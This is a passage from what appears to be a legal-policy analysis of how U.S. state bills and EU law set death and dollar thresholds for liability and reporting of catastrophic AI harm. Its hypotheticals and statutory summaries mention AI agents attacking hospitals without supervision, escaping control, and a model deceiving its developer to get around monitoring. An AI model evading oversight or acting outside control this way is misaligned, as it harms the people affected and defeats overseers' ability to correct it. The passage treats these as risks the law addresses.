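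Capabilities are hard to define, however. Ramakrishnan considers a rule limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities and asks which models it would cover. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would surely qualify. One that can find flaws in sophisticated code might, and one that finds flaws in simple code probably wouldn't. He argues that the only sensible way to draw the line is to compare the risks of releasing the model with the justification for doing so, which courts already do in negligence cases. He adds that as dangerous capabilities spread, releasing a model that helps defenders more than attackers may become socially useful, and strict liability would not account for that benefit.

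Computing power is easier to measure. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act as support for wider duties of care. The Act uses computing thresholds and capability assessments to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever the models' intended use.

But computing power is a crude measure of danger. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for frontier models, a developer could match today's performance in three years with about one-sixteenth of the computation, and a fixed threshold would not cover its model. Weil adds in his AXRP interview that two models of the same size can differ greatly in safety, so a charge based on size does not reward a developer for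 making its model safer.

### Making competitors share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of the damage, the other developers should pay the rest. This would reduce the judgment-proof problem. Friedman models the plan on the state funds that cover the customers of failed insurers, but it also resembles the pool that American nuclear plants pay into.

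The threshold here determines who pays after a court has found someone liable. Friedman's simplest version uses an exhaustion threshold, under which the other developers owe nothing until the responsible one has spent all it has. This keeps the responsible developer from taking risks at the others' expense. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less careful rival buy its assets. He suggests instead setting the threshold at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's capacity to pay, or letting a public authority decide. Any of these could let the company survive, but would give it more reason to take risks. To counter that, he suggests treating the other developers' payments as loans.

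Friedman hopes that developers will watch each other and share safety tools if they have to pay for each other's disasters. Developers know more about each other's technology than a regulator does. How well this works depends on how the law divides the cost. He would charge riskier companies more, but the measures he mentions, which are computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, reflect a company's size. A large, careful developer would pay more than a small, reckless one, and could not reduce its share by being more careful.

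The plan also has no effect unless a court first finds a developer liable. Some disasters would cost more than even the whole industry could pay. Friedman estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

### Negligence for the largest disasters?

Ramakrishnan gives the most detailed reply to the advocates of strict liability, arguing that bankruptcy is a reason to prefer negligence. A strictly liable developer gains nothing by making a disaster smaller if the smaller disaster would still bankrupt it. Under negligence, it can avoid liability entirely by taking reasonable care, which gives it a reason to be careful. Its lawyers can also tell its executives that good safety practice protects them from ruin.

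One of his examples has a developer with $5 billion, a possible catastrophe that would cost $200 billion, and three safety programmes to choose from. His figures for cost and risk give these totals:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability | Cost plus expected harm to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
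| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer that looked only at its own costs would choose the basic programme, which is the worst for society. If courts instead apply negligence and treat the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic programme's $60 million. Negligence therefore gives the better result, as Ramakrishnan argues.

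But a negligence rule can't make a company spend more on safety than it expects to lose by ignoring the rule. If courts required the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, complying would cost the developer $200 million. It would do better to stay with the basic programme and risk its $5 billion.

Still, the argument is a problem for bills that switch from negligence to strict liability above a high threshold. They would apply strict liability to the very disasters a developer can't pay for, where it does least to encourage care. Compulsory insurance would weaken this objection, because an insurer with more money at stake would charge for the extra risk.

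Weil has a different objection to negligence, which is that courts ask only whether the defendant skipped a specific precaution. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding, not whether he needed to drive an SUV. Likewise, Weil argues, courts won't ask whether a developer should have built a model at all when nobody knows how to make it safe. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent; the developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

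In 2024, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung regarded tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that tort law should have the leading role. He has said that regulators don't know which steps would make a model safe, and that liability leaves it to developers, who know more, to find out. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) he answered Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who feared that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers.

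In later work, Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, reject a single rule for all AI harm. They would assign negligence, products liability, strict liability or a special statute depending on how the system is used and the type of injury. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable while still allowing negligence and products liability claims.

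## 2024 to 2025: California and New York define catastrophe in numbers

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, defined AI catastrophe and included a threshold of $500 million. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Journalists and campaigners gave conflicting accounts of when a developer would be liable under the bill.

### Critical harm in SB 1047

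In its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models that someone made by training one of these further, if the extra training was large enough and cost over $10 million. Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
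- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it
- other grave harm to public safety of comparable severity

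A weapon that contaminated a city centre but killed nobody would not fit the first description, which has no alternative threshold in dollars, but it might fit the last.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". The hospital agent from the first example caused $400 million of damage, which was below the bill's dollar threshold, so its case would have depended on whether sixty deaths were enough. A 2013 federal statute counts three deaths in one incident as a "mass killing", but a developer's lawyers could have argued that "mass casualties" must mean far more because the bill used the phrase alongside nuclear weapons. The bill's dollar figures would have risen with inflation, unlike those in the nuclear regulation.

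### Duty, penalty and the right to sue

The safety duty depended on the threshold. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The developer also had to take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release a model that posed such a risk. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

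The penalties had a much lower threshold. The attorney general could seek one whenever a violation caused any death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, without showing $500 million of damage or even a risk of it. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power and secures the model carelessly, and thieves copy the model and use it to take $3 million from a pension fund. Because the developer broke the security rule and a theft followed, it could owe up to 10 percent of its computing cost, or $20 million. For a later violation, the limit would be 30 percent.

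A developer that obeyed the bill would owe no penalty if its model gave a patient fatal advice. The patient's widow could still sue for negligence because the bill preserved existing rights and remedies, but it gave injured people no new claim. The attorney general could recover damages, including punitive damages, but the enforcement section didn't specify whether victims would receive them.

Michigan Public (2024) described SB 1047 too broadly when it reported that companies would be legally liable for harm caused by AI models, because it left out the need for a violation. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) made the same omission. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by campaigners for the bill, described enforcement too narrowly. It referred to developers that caused "severe harm" or an imminent threat, although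 minor harm was enough. Fortune (2024) came closest to an accurate description by tying the $500 million figure to the duty to take reasonable care.

Two other provisions dealt with companies that try to avoid liability. One would have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill onto users. The other would have let courts disregard a developer's arrangement of subsidiaries if it was set up to escape liability, and hold the related companies jointly liable. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law has similar provisions.

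### The governor's objections

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a dangerous setting or for critical decisions. He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

Newsom was right that the shutdown and audit rules would have applied to a large model that only summarised emails. Supporters answered that the bill would affect few companies and that little in it was unusual. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that a company spending less than $100 million on a model would face almost no requirements, and that reasonable care is already the default standard in common law. After the veto, he argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that a government can't enforce limits on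 use against users, let alone against the systems themselves. His argument seems stronger than Newsom's for catastrophic harms, because the bill was mainly about thieves, terrorists and AI agents acting alone, none of which keep to the setting a regulator approved.

Newsom also objected that a threshold based on cost could miss "smaller, specialized models" that were just as dangerous, and so give the public false confidence. This was a real weakness, because although a state agency would have revised the computing threshold every year from 2027, the bill fixed the $100 million minimum except for inflation adjustments, so it would have missed more models as training became cheaper.

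This is an argument for a broader bill, but exactly a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, which also leaves out small models. Its opening findings acknowledge that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. SB 53 differed from SB 1047 mostly in the burden it placed on developers, so the exclusion of small models was probably not why he vetoed SB 1047.

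### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts. It advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this concept to justify SB 53's pathways. A search engine can lead someone to papers on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the papers and guide the person through making a pathogen.

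The text that AGORA reproduces defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must follow one of the pathways in the first section: expert help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or listed crime, or escape from control.

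The statute requires both one of these pathways and the specified number of victims, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives. Under that reading, a model that stole one person's savings could count as a catastrophic risk.

The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft. Manslaughter is missing, so an unsupervised agent that kills through gross negligence doesn't qualify unless it also escapes control or carries out a cyberattack. SB 1047 would have covered it. Besides falls in the value of shares, the law excludes:

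- information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model
- lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military strike
- harm caused together with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute

The reporting duty uses a separate list of "critical safety incidents", most of which have a far lower threshold. One death or injury is enough if it results from the loss of control of a frontier model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A catastrophe as defined above also counts. Even if no one is harmed, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.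 If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Property damage matters much less here. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft made loss of control reportable if it damaged property. The final list requires death or injury. A developer therefore need not report that a model escaped control and destroyed $900 million of data without hurting anyone, unless the incident also involved the kind of deception just described.

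Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The penalty provision covers only "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty provision sets no penalty if they don't.

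As in the hospital example, SB 53 leaves compensation to ordinary tort law. A claimant's lawyer might quote the legislature's statement that safety depends on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this statement of intent creates no duty.

### The single-incident rule

The July draft required more than 100 victims, but they could come from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law counts only victims of a single incident. The same revision made the law broader for one large event but narrower for a series of small ones. The committee's September analysis lists narrower definitions among the concessions to opponents, but doesn't specifically mention this change.

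The final wording is slightly ambiguous because "arising from a single incident" directly follows the words about property. One could read the phrase as applying only to the $1 billion threshold, so that deaths could add up over time. The committee applied it to both thresholds, which is the more natural reading. Neither California nor New York defines "incident".

Some limit on aggregation is defensible, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will be connected to many deaths every year and could otherwise pass the threshold merely by being popular. But SB 53's pathways already exclude most of those deaths, since bad advice and ordinary malfunctions don't qualify. Much of what the single-incident rule excludes is repeated serious misconduct by the same model, which seems worth counting.

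### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, argued in a State Senate release that it would remove the largest companies' incentive to put profit ahead of safety.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence without meaningful human intervention. The definition did not require the harm to come from a single incident.

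As in SB 1047, a developer could not release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, without proving that anyone had been hurt. SB 1047's penalties of 10 and 30 percent would come to the same amounts for a model costing $100 million, so the drafters may have started from those percentages.

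The Act also partly addressed Newsom's point about small models. It covered a model that cost as little as $5 million if its developer had made it by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. But the developer also had to have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, so the Act would not have covered a rival that only copied someone else's model cheaply.

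One provision would have made misuse cases difficult. If a human attacker inflicted the harm, the developer would have been responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. In the earlier pathogen example, staff put the chance of an attack at one in twenty, so the chief executive could argue that an attack was not a probable consequence.

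Critics said that the Act would burden the state's 9,000 start-ups. *RTFB the RAISE Act* answered that "exactly zero" of them would have had to do anything, which is plausible given the $100 million requirement. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected to the power the Act gave the executive, but misstated the threshold as 100 million people seriously hurt, when it was 100. A stronger objection was that "reasonable" was vague. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted it.

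Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment became law as Senate Bill S8828 and delays enforcement to January 2027. The amendment also replaces "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that California uses the same definition.

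The Assembly's version of the amendment (New York State Assembly, 2026) also drops the ban on risky releases, the special provision for distilled models and the test for human attackers. It defines a large developer by revenue instead of spending, which changes who is covered (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025). A laboratory that had spent $1 billion on training but sold nothing would have been a large developer under the first version but isn't under the amended one.

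New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication. Large developers must file details of their ownership with the office every two years and pay for its work.

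### The four texts compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Mass casualties, undefined, or at least $500 million (weapons: mass casualties only) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | At least 100 killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Pathway | Weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, crimes with limited oversight, comparable grave harm | Expert help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or listed crimes, escape from control | Weapons, crimes without meaningful human intervention | Same as SB 53 |
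| Aggregation rule | No general rule; a series of cyberattacks can count together | Single incident | None stated | Single incident |
| Covered developer | Trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations for over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Same as SB 53, for models with a link to New York |
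| Legal consequence | Reasonable care and a ban on risky releases; penalties of up to 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | Planning, publication and reporting; up to $1 million per violation | Safeguards and a ban on risky releases; up to $10 million, then $30 million | Planning, publication and reporting; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who may enforce | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for filing failures |

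### Forty deaths in one night, two hundred in a year

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a hospital's computers and 40 patients die in one night. Nobody else is badly hurt and there is little property damage.

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, 40 deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe, but 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries, a total of 51, would be enough. Even without those injuries, the developer must report the attack if it lost control of the agent, because a loss of control that causes even one death must be reported. But if a criminal ordered the attack and the agent obeyed, the developer could argue that nobody lost control of the agent, and it might not have to report the attack.

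The first version of the RAISE Act used a figure of 100 victims to define the risk that developers had to avoid. If a developer had released an agent with an unreasonable risk of killing 100 people, the attorney general could have sought $10 million whether the agent killed 40 people or none. Whether 40 deaths counted as "mass casualties" would also have mattered little under SB 1047. If the attorney general proved a violation, such as a careless release, one resulting death would have been enough to support a penalty.

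Now suppose the agent attacks a different hospital every few days for a year, killing one or two patients each time and 200 in total. That exceeds the threshold of 100 in the original RAISE Act, which had no rule against adding the attacks together. SB 1047 mentioned a "series of cyberattacks", and a court would very likely have accepted 200 deaths as mass casualties.

Under the two laws that survived, each attack is probably a separate incident with at most two victims. The attorney general could argue that one agent using one method is a single continuing incident, but the "course of conduct" wording in the July draft would have made that argument much easier. The developer would still have to report every fatal attack in which it had lost control of the agent, perhaps filing more than a hundred reports.

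The threshold could also apply because it concerns foreseeable risk. After a month of these attacks, a large developer's staff should be wondering whether the agent could disable a big hospital and kill 51 people at once. If it plausibly could, the catastrophic risk exists before 51 people have died, and the company must manage it as its published framework describes.

The result also depends on how the harm happens. If a chatbot encouraged 200 users to kill themselves over a year, SB 1047 might have applied, since encouraging a suicide is a felony in California, but that crime isn't on SB 53's list. None of the four texts would give the families a new claim in any of these cases.

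### Where the numbers came from

The documents reviewed give no reason for choosing thresholds of 50 or 100 people, or of $500 million or $1 billion. The findings that open SB 1047 and SB 53 discuss catastrophic risk without explaining the figures, and the original RAISE Act has no findings. Newsom's veto message criticises SB 1047's cost and computing-power thresholds but never mentions the $500 million. The Assembly committee's explanation of SB 53's definition defends the pathways but states the numbers without justifying them. A legislator may have given a reason in a hearing or a letter.

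New York's final law took its threshold of 50 victims from California, along with the rest of the definition. California may first have borrowed from New York, since its July draft had almost the same figures as the RAISE Act, which New York had passed the month before. But nothing explains why California then halved the number of victims required while weakening most of the bill.

The exact death threshold probably matters little for planning. A developer has to judge what its model could do, and it's hard to think of an AI capability that could kill 60 people in a single incident but not 110. The threshold matters more after a disaster, when officials can compare it with the actual death toll.

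## 2020 to 2026: Europe removes loss thresholds from compensation and defines systemic risk

The European Union (EU) uses scale to decide which AI developers need special supervision, much as California and New York do with numbers of victims and dollar losses. It also used scale to limit compensation. Strict liability for defective products covered property damage only above a minimum loss, and member states could cap a producer's total liability to injured victims. A new directive, an EU law that each member state must write into its own law, abolishes both limits from December 2026.

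### The €500 minimum and the €70 million ceiling

*Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) made producers strictly liable for damage from defective products, meaning products less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The claimant had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the producer had been careless.

An injured person could claim any amount, but damage to private property counted only above 500 ECU (later €500), because the drafters wanted to avoid too many lawsuits. This threshold applied to each claimant separately, so small losses to many people could not be combined to reach it. The wording also left unclear how much claimants could recover for larger losses. Germany subtracts €500 from every award, so a €600 loss yields €100, while Britain, then a member, allowed recovery of the full loss once it exceeded £275.

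France left the minimum out of its law, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that France had to apply it. The judges noted that people with smaller losses could still sue under the ordinary law of contract or negligence. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) reports that a 2018 evaluation found the minimum too restrictive, and that the consumer organisation BEUC thought it denied victims an effective remedy. *Product Liability*, by the German think tank cep, similarly observes that thresholds discourage people from pursuing small claims.

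A country could choose to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, as long as the ceiling was at least 70 million ECU. The ceiling aggregated claims very broadly, since everyone hurt by the same defect shared one sum. Germany set its ceiling at €85 million. If a defect injured 1,000 people there and each had losses of €170,000, each would receive half that amount.

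A ceiling on a producer's total liability makes the producer easier to insure, but it reduces each victim's compensation only when a defect has hurt a great many people. Even the governments that adopted the 1985 directive considered a ceiling inappropriate in most of their legal traditions, and allowed it as a concession to the others.

### The Parliament's proposal of 2020

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a liability law for AI. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. A system would be high-risk, and listed in an annex, if it acted autonomously and had significant potential to cause harm at random, beyond what people could reasonably expect. Operators of all other AI could escape liability by proving that they had taken due care.

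"Operator" covered both whoever ran the system and a company that controlled the underlying technology and kept supporting it. In the case of the hospital agent that brought down a power grid, both the hospital group and the developer could have counted as operators.

The Parliament capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury and at €1 million for property damage and some serious non-physical harm. It also kept a €500 minimum for property damage if the victim had a contract claim against the operator. People harmed by the same operation of the same system would apparently have shared the capped sum. If sixty people had died, the cap would have allowed about €33,000 per family, though the families could have sought more under product liability law if they could prove a defect.

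Trout's later plan for "Critical AI Occurrences" had a similar structure, but its cap was perhaps $200 billion, about 100,000 times the Parliament's. The Parliament's cap would have made the insurance affordable but done little for the victims of a catastrophe.

Instead of adopting the plan, the Commission proposed two directives in September 2022, one to replace the 1985 rules on defective products and one on negligence claims over AI.

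### A directive with neither limit

Only the first became law. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. This settles a question that American courts still dispute. Any natural person can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or the destruction of private data. There is no minimum loss, and member states may no longer cap liability. They also can't bring the minimum back, because they may not make the rules stricter or looser except where the directive allows it.

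If the hospital case happened in Europe, the families could claim compensation without proving carelessness, whether one person died or sixty. Another party's failings don't reduce a victim's compensation, so the developer would have to pay in full despite the neglected generators, then try to recover a share from the hospital group.

Making defects and causation easier to prove may help victims more than ending the €500 minimum. According to the European Commission, 53 percent of rejected claims under the old directive failed because the claimant couldn't prove the defect or the causal link. Under the new directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to hand over evidence. The court must presume a defect if the developer refuses, if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When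 a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, unless the country has removed this defence for that type of product. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, rather than by what the developer knew, so a company gains nothing under this defence by not testing its own model. This is an improvement on thresholds that depend on a developer's own findings.

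The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the reform let people bring claims of any value, and thought strict liability was the wrong tool for psychological harm and lost data. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, warned of greater legal uncertainty for makers of technology-intensive goods. The concern about uncertainty has some merit, since courts will have to decide how safe the public is entitled to expect an AI model to be.

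The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* confirms that the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released in November 2026 would stay under the old rules until a substantial modification made it a new product. An update or the model's own continuous learning could count as such a modification.

Many countries are late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that about a third of the 27 member states had published draft laws. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), since updated to August 2026, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws and eight more countries as having published bills. Others may have acted since. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't invoke the directive against a company, because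 directives bind governments. They would have to rely on judges reading the old national law generously, or try to sue the state.

### A million ruined loads of washing

Suppose a household AI agent runs people's washing machines. In a million homes, a faulty update makes it choose the hottest cycle, and each household loses €300 worth of clothes. The total damage is €300 million.

Under the 1985 directive, the developer owes these people nothing, because no single claim reaches €500. They would have to use ordinary national law. If 10,000 households had lost €30,000 each instead, the total would be the same, but the directive would cover all of it, or all but €5 million in a country that subtracts €500 per claim. (This assumes that the court accepts software as a product, which was unclear under the old rules.)

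Under the new directive, each household can claim its €300, but most probably won't, because a lawsuit costs more than the clothes. Collective actions can change this. The new directive allows them, and a 2020 EU law requires every member state to let approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people at once. A collective action would not have helped under the old directive, because each household's claim was worth nothing.

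Countries can choose whether consumers must sign up or belong to the case unless they leave it. Germany requires them to sign up, while the Netherlands and Portugal can include their own residents automatically. Consumers who live in another country must always sign up. The difference could be very large. In the table, the shares of people who claim are invented, and the fault had a one in ten chance of occurring:

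| How people claim | Share who claim | Developer pays if the fault occurs | Expected payment beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually | 1% | €3 million | €0.3 million |
| Collective action, sign-up required | 10% | €30 million | €3 million |
| Collective action, automatic inclusion | 95% | €285 million | €28.5 million |

On these numbers, a €5 million test that would have caught the fault would be worth buying only under the last arrangement, even though the expected harm was €30 million. A developer that expects few people to claim is in a similar position to a judgment-proof one, because both pay for only part of the harm. Removing the minimum loss gives people with small losses a claim, but may not change the developer's behaviour unless someone can combine the claims cheaply.

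A single case also avoids the many small lawsuits that worried the drafters in 1985. Companies may find one €285 million case more alarming than 10,000 small ones, but €285 million is roughly the damage they caused.

### What the directive still leaves out

The new directive has no threshold of scale, but it limits who can claim and for what. It excludes:

- pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or damage to property or data
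- discrimination and privacy violations by themselves
- losses of companies and other organisations
- property used only for work, and data used for work even partly
- the defective product itself
- free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity
- nuclear accidents covered by international conventions

A designer who uses one laptop for work and leisure could therefore claim for the laptop but not for her clients' files. In the hospital case, most of the $400 million of property damage presumably fell on companies, which couldn't use the directive. The directive might not cover any losses from a payment network shutdown. Victims it doesn't cover would depend on contracts or national negligence law.

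Information isn't a product either. In 2021, before the new directive, the European Court of Justice rejected a product liability claim by a newspaper reader who had followed printed advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours. In Europe, the families of the sixty people whom a chatbot persuaded to stop taking their medication would each have a claim, without needing to add up the deaths. But the developer could argue that the chatbot had only supplied information. The families would reply that the software giving the advice was defective. That seems the better argument, but courts haven't settled the question.

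The directive also doesn't require developers to buy insurance, so victims may recover little from a bankrupt company even though its liability is unlimited. It lets countries set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims who can't collect compensation from anyone.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The other 2022 proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing for negligence. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. The directive set no minimum number of victims. It would have been most useful to people the product rules did not cover, such as a job applicant rejected by a discriminatory model. The Commission deferred the Parliament's idea of strict liability with compulsory insurance to a review five years later.

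In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Many businesses and some governments thought the new product rules and the AI Act made the proposal unnecessary, and the Commission was trying to simplify digital regulation. Axel Voss, who was leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, objected that withdrawal would benefit only the big technology companies.

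Tran reads the two directives together as a sign that European institutions recognise a gap in liability for AI. The withdrawal suggests that they agree much less on how far to close it. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that it is now unclear whether claimants will get access to developers' documentation. That is too pessimistic for claimants under the new product directive, which gives them a right to ask for it, but fair for everyone else.

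### Three definitions in the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and gives injured people no right to damages. Three of its definitions involve scale or severity.

| Term | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | A risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, through their reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and that can spread at scale to the products built on them | The developer must test the model, reduce the risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |
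| Serious incident | An incident or malfunction that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, their providers must tell a national authority within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the disruption of infrastructure |
| Widespread infringement | A breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms people in at least two countries besides the one where it began or the company is based, or that one operator commits in at least three countries at once | The deadline for reporting falls to 2 days |

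The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to be classed as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate other models. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, the Commission considers factors such as a model's size, autonomy and reach, and presumes a large market impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. A developer that breaches its duties can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

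A model can pose a systemic risk without causing any deaths, and a single death is enough to make an event a serious incident. But the infrastructure clause requires disruption that is both serious and irreversible. If the power came back after a weekend, the hospital blackout might not qualify. The provider would then have up to ten days to report it, the deadline for incidents involving deaths, instead of two days.

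These duties may not apply to the washing machine case, though the households can still claim compensation. The Act doesn't specify whether a million losses of €300 add up to serious harm to property, and an agent that does laundry probably isn't a high-risk system.

### Systemic risk and the standard of care

Aidan Kierans and three co-authors argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that the Act's concept of systemic risk should shape what counts as reasonable care. A frontier model's capabilities may make it dangerous during training, before anyone outside the company uses it. The developer's duty of care should therefore start before release and include documentation and audits throughout development.

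They rely mostly on American law. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not fitting a working radio receiver, even though most owners hadn't fitted one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at stake. They infer that a court could likewise treat voluntary guidance as evidence of reasonable care. For example, NIST, the US standards agency, advises having a plan for halting development of a system that poses unacceptable risk. They argue that a developer without such a plan has breached its duty and is liable for the damage that follows.

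The tugboat case supports the idea that courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice. But the judges in that case could name the missing precaution, a radio, and explain that the crew would have heard the storm warnings with it. The label "systemic risk" identifies models that deserve more caution, but not the precaution that was missing. A halting plan is more specific, but the claimant must still show that it would have prevented her injury. If the hospital agent's developer had seen nothing alarming in its tests, it would not have used the plan.

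In Europe, the standard of care matters less to injured people, because the new directive doesn't require them to prove negligence. If a developer skipped tests that the AI Act requires, injured people could argue that it broke a mandatory safety rule and that the court should presume a defect. It is uncertain whether judges will treat the Act's duties on general-purpose models as such rules. The standard of care matters more to the bank or the grid company, which can't use the directive and may have to prove negligence.

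If a court adopted the 10²⁵ figure as part of the standard of care, it would also create a problem for victims of smaller models, because a developer just below the figure could argue that a lower standard applied to it, even if its model was just as dangerous. The Act uses the figure to select companies for supervision, where some arbitrary line is hard to avoid, but a judge deciding a case after harm has occurred can examine the model itself.

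## 2026: the same threshold as a shield in Illinois and as a trigger in a model bill

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, which would have protected an AI developer from liability if the death toll was high. In July, an advocacy group published a model bill that would make the developer strictly liable at almost the same death toll.

### What the Illinois shield covered

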